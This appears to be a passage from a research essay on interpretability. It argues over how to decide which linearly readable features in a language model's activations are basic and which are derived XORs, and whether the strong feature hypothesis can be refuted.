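A list with a and c therefore contains the same information as a list with a and b. For example, we could replace "in French" and "mentions a dog" with "in French" and "in French or mentions a dog, but not both". The second list sounds contrived, but perhaps only because English has short expressions for French and dogs.

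In Marks's statements about cities, neither truth nor the match between city and country sounds contrived as a basic feature. Truth, negation and the match are each the XOR of the other two, or the opposite of that XOR. Someone who starts from the meaning of the sentence will treat truth as basic, while someone who starts from the words will probably choose the match.

The activations may give no reason to prefer either list. If a, b and c have perpendicular directions and equal salience, the four possible cases lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A reflection of this shape can swap any two of the three features, so the geometry doesn't distinguish any of them as derived from the other two. With two independent features and their XOR, any two of the three can serve as the basic pair. If all the parities of three features are readable, there are 28 possible basic lists, and the number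 rises to 840 for four features and about 10²³ for ten.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes the features in the weighted sum that makes up the activations from the features that a weighted sum can read out. One might hope that this settles the question, with the basic features in the sum and the derived ones merely readable. Consider the average activations for two features with an interaction w:

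h₀ + a·u + b·v + (a AND b)·w.

The XOR is readable here but has no term of its own. However, a AND b equals (a + b − c)/2, so we can write exactly the same activations as

h₀ + a·(u + w/2) + b·(v + w/2) − c·(w/2).

Now there is a term for the XOR but not for the AND. We can't choose between these descriptions by readability or by requiring that the activations be a weighted sum, so we need some further criterion.

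### Choosing by salience

The simplest criterion is to keep the directions along which the activations vary most. If w is short compared with u and v, then a and b are basic and everything that depends on w is derived. This agrees with the common-sense view that "Alice" and "not" are basic and their XOR is derived, since the XOR appeared only among Marks's later principal components.

But salience depends on how often a feature changes as well as on how strongly the network responds to it. A feature present in half the inputs has about 25 times the variance of one that is present in 1% of them and moves the activations by the same distance. On ordinary text, a rare feature can therefore look less important than the XOR of two common ones. This is a problem for safety checks, since the features that matter most might be ones the model very seldom uses.

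The ranking can also change from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues found this for truth and the match between city and country. One could keep a separate list of basic features for each layer, but then whether a feature is basic would depend on the layer and the dataset, so it would not be a property of the model as a whole.

### Choosing by sparsity

The next candidate is the list with the fewest active features, which seems a natural choice because the strong hypothesis already requires features to be sparse. Which list that is depends on how common the features are and how often they occur together.

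| Case | a present | b present | a XOR b present | Sparsest list of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rare, independent | 1% | 1% | 2% | a and b |
| One common, one rare, independent | 50% | 1% | 50% | b with either of the others |
| Usually together | 10% | 10% | 2% | the XOR with either a or b |

In the first case, sparsity gives the expected answer. The second case resembles truth and negation in ordinary text, if about half of the claims are true and few contain "not", so sparsity doesn't distinguish truth from the match. In the third case, a and b occur together on 9% of inputs, and their XOR is a rare exception. Sparsity makes the XOR basic, which may even be reasonable. If a and b are an opening and a closing bracket, their XOR marks the lines where one is missing.

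Sparse autoencoders apply this criterion in practice, but they must also reconstruct the activations. With two features and an interaction, three directions (plus a constant) can reproduce all four averages in several ways. The table shows how many directions are in use in each case.

| Directions in the list | Neither present | One present | Both present | Average if the cases are equally common |
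|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, a AND b | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.25 |
| a, b, a XOR b | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| "only a", "only b", "both" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The sparsest list gives every combination of a and b its own direction, like the nine coloured shapes, and doesn't include a or b themselves as features. The list with an XOR direction is the least sparse of the three. When a and b are rare, it uses two directions in nearly every case where the others use one.

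An autoencoder may therefore fail to find a direction for an XOR that a linear probe reads perfectly. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether sparse autoencoders recover the XORs of unrelated features. By this reasoning, we would learn more from a negative result about which directions autoencoder training favors than about the model. A positive result would also need careful interpretation. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

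### Choosing the shortest description

If sparsity alone rewards long lists of features, we could ask for the shortest complete description instead. This removes most of the inflation, because a description that lists 10,000 features can replace 50 million entries for their pairwise XORs with one sentence explaining how to compute them.

The interactions still need a description, since they determine how clearly each XOR can be read. If every pair of features in the 10,000-neuron layer had an unrelated interaction vector, listing them all would take 500 billion numbers. But the layer's 100 million input weights determine every interaction, so listing the features and the weights is much shorter than giving each combination its own entry.

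Description length can sometimes choose between a, b and a, c as well. Suppose the interaction is zero, so that the activations are h₀ + a·u + b·v. In terms of a and c, the same activations are

h₀ + a·(u + v) + c·v − 2(a AND c)·v.

This version needs an extra term, so the first list is better. The first list loses this advantage if the XOR has a prominent direction of its own, as in the tetrahedron, because then every list of two features needs a third term.

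Nobody knows how to find the shortest description of a large network, and which description is shortest depends on the language used and the error allowed. The shortest description also may not be a list of features. For example, a description of the universal AND layer in terms of its 10,000 counters is shorter than one in terms of its ANDs. If descriptions of circuits were consistently shorter than descriptions of features, and equally accurate, Smith's suspicion that circuits come first would be right.

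### Readable and used

*The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* defines both the weak and the strong form of the hypothesis in terms of features *used by* networks. An XOR that is readable but unused therefore doesn't belong on the list, and it neither supports nor undermines the hypothesis. Marks didn't require that a model use a feature when he defined linear representation, so his result alone can't add XORs to Smith's list.

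The condition matters because features that are readable but unused are easy to produce. According to the theorem by Hänni and colleagues, even an untrained random layer can contain them.

Shi and colleagues divide claims about a feature into six levels. The first is that some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess made without the activations, and the second is that a decoder of a stated kind reads it accurately. The third is that researchers have identified the feature's own direction. The fourth is that the network behaves as before when researchers replace its activations with a reconstruction. The fifth is that an intervention changes behaviour through the expected pathway, and the sixth is that an account correctly predicts the results of new interventions. Marks's probes reach the second level. No published experiment seems to have reached the fifth level for the XOR of two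 unrelated features.

The choice between lists would complicate such an experiment. Suppose a, b and their XOR each have a direction, and a and b are both absent. Pushing the activations along the direction for a alone gives the readings a = 1, b = 0 and XOR = 0. No input produces this combination, since the XOR of 1 and 0 is 1. To imitate an input with a present and b absent, researchers must push along the XOR direction too. If they want to change a and keep the XOR fixed, they must also change b. So they have to decide whether to hold b or the XOR constant, which is close to deciding which features are basic.

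This may affect attempts to steer models. One of Smith's commenters tested many steering vectors with collaborators and found that a lot of concepts didn't steer well. The commenter took this as weak evidence that the models don't represent those concepts linearly. But steering along a correct direction could also fail because it leaves the derived features inconsistent with the basic one.

Use is also a matter of degree. In a wide layer, almost any later neuron will have a small overlap with w, so almost every interaction has some effect. As Shi and colleagues point out, a later layer may also use a feature without reading its value accurately, so poor readability doesn't rule out use.

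Despite these difficulties, use is the only criterion that concerns what the network does with its activations. It can also distinguish a from a XOR b even when the tetrahedron is perfectly symmetrical. If a later neuron's weights align with the direction for a and are perpendicular to the other two, that neuron uses a. If the later layers contain many neurons that use a or b in this way and hardly any that use the XOR, we have good reason to call a and b basic.

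### Could any result refute the hypothesis?

If the list of features can be any length, no activations could count against the strong feature hypothesis. Suppose m Boolean features completely determine the activations. We can start with a vector for the input where no feature is active, then add a vector for each feature, then one for each AND of two features, and so on, correcting the remaining error each time. With 2ᵐ vectors, this reproduces any activations, including those of a network that has nothing to do with features. Requiring that few features be active at once doesn't help by itself, because we could instead list one direction for each complete combination of the m features, and only one of those is ever active at a time.

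The hypothesis therefore has content only if something keeps the list of features short. Smith thought its strength was a virtue because strong claims are easy to contradict. He pointed to evidence that some features need more than one dimension, and Shi and colleagues also report concepts that span several dimensions and quantities that vary along curves. But Smith expected that people could make the hypothesis fit such cases by adding enough complications or defining "feature" more vaguely. Another commenter doubted that researchers could use existing methods to tell whether the hypothesis is false or whether it is true but its features make no sense to people.

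Smith also mentioned the prediction that if a network has a true set of features, sparse autoencoders should settle on it once they are wide enough, perhaps with a visible change in how their error falls as they get wider. He knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. The prediction is a fair test of the hypothesis only if the autoencoder's training rewards the true features, and the two-feature example suggests that it may not.

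Each criterion leaves a different opening for refutation, and a defender could escape each of them.

| What belongs on the list | A result that would count against the hypothesis | How a defender could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Everything readable | None | Add an entry for each new function |
| Salient directions | Removing the faint remainder changes behaviour | Lower the cut-off |
| Sparse directions | Wider autoencoders never settle on one list | Blame the autoencoder |
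| The shortest description | A description without features is shorter and equally accurate | Choose a language that favours features |
| Used features | An important mechanism doesn't work through directions | Call the remainder noise |

Researchers can block most of these escapes by fixing the cut-off, the language or the method before they look at the results. They can test the last one, that everything outside the list is noise, by rebuilding the activations from the list alone. If the rest is noise, the network's behaviour should not change. If performance falls, the missing part was not noise, and the defender has to lengthen the list or give up the claim.

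The strong hypothesis could pass this test and still be of little help to safety researchers. Smith mentions an autoencoder with 34 million features, whose makers at Anthropic thought the model might contain orders of magnitude more. Those features have about 578 trillion pairwise XORs. If a model used only a few of these XORs, researchers could find them by following the computation and add them to the list. If it used most of them, each could have its own direction and meaning, as the hypothesis requires, but checking them at one per second would take about 18 million years.
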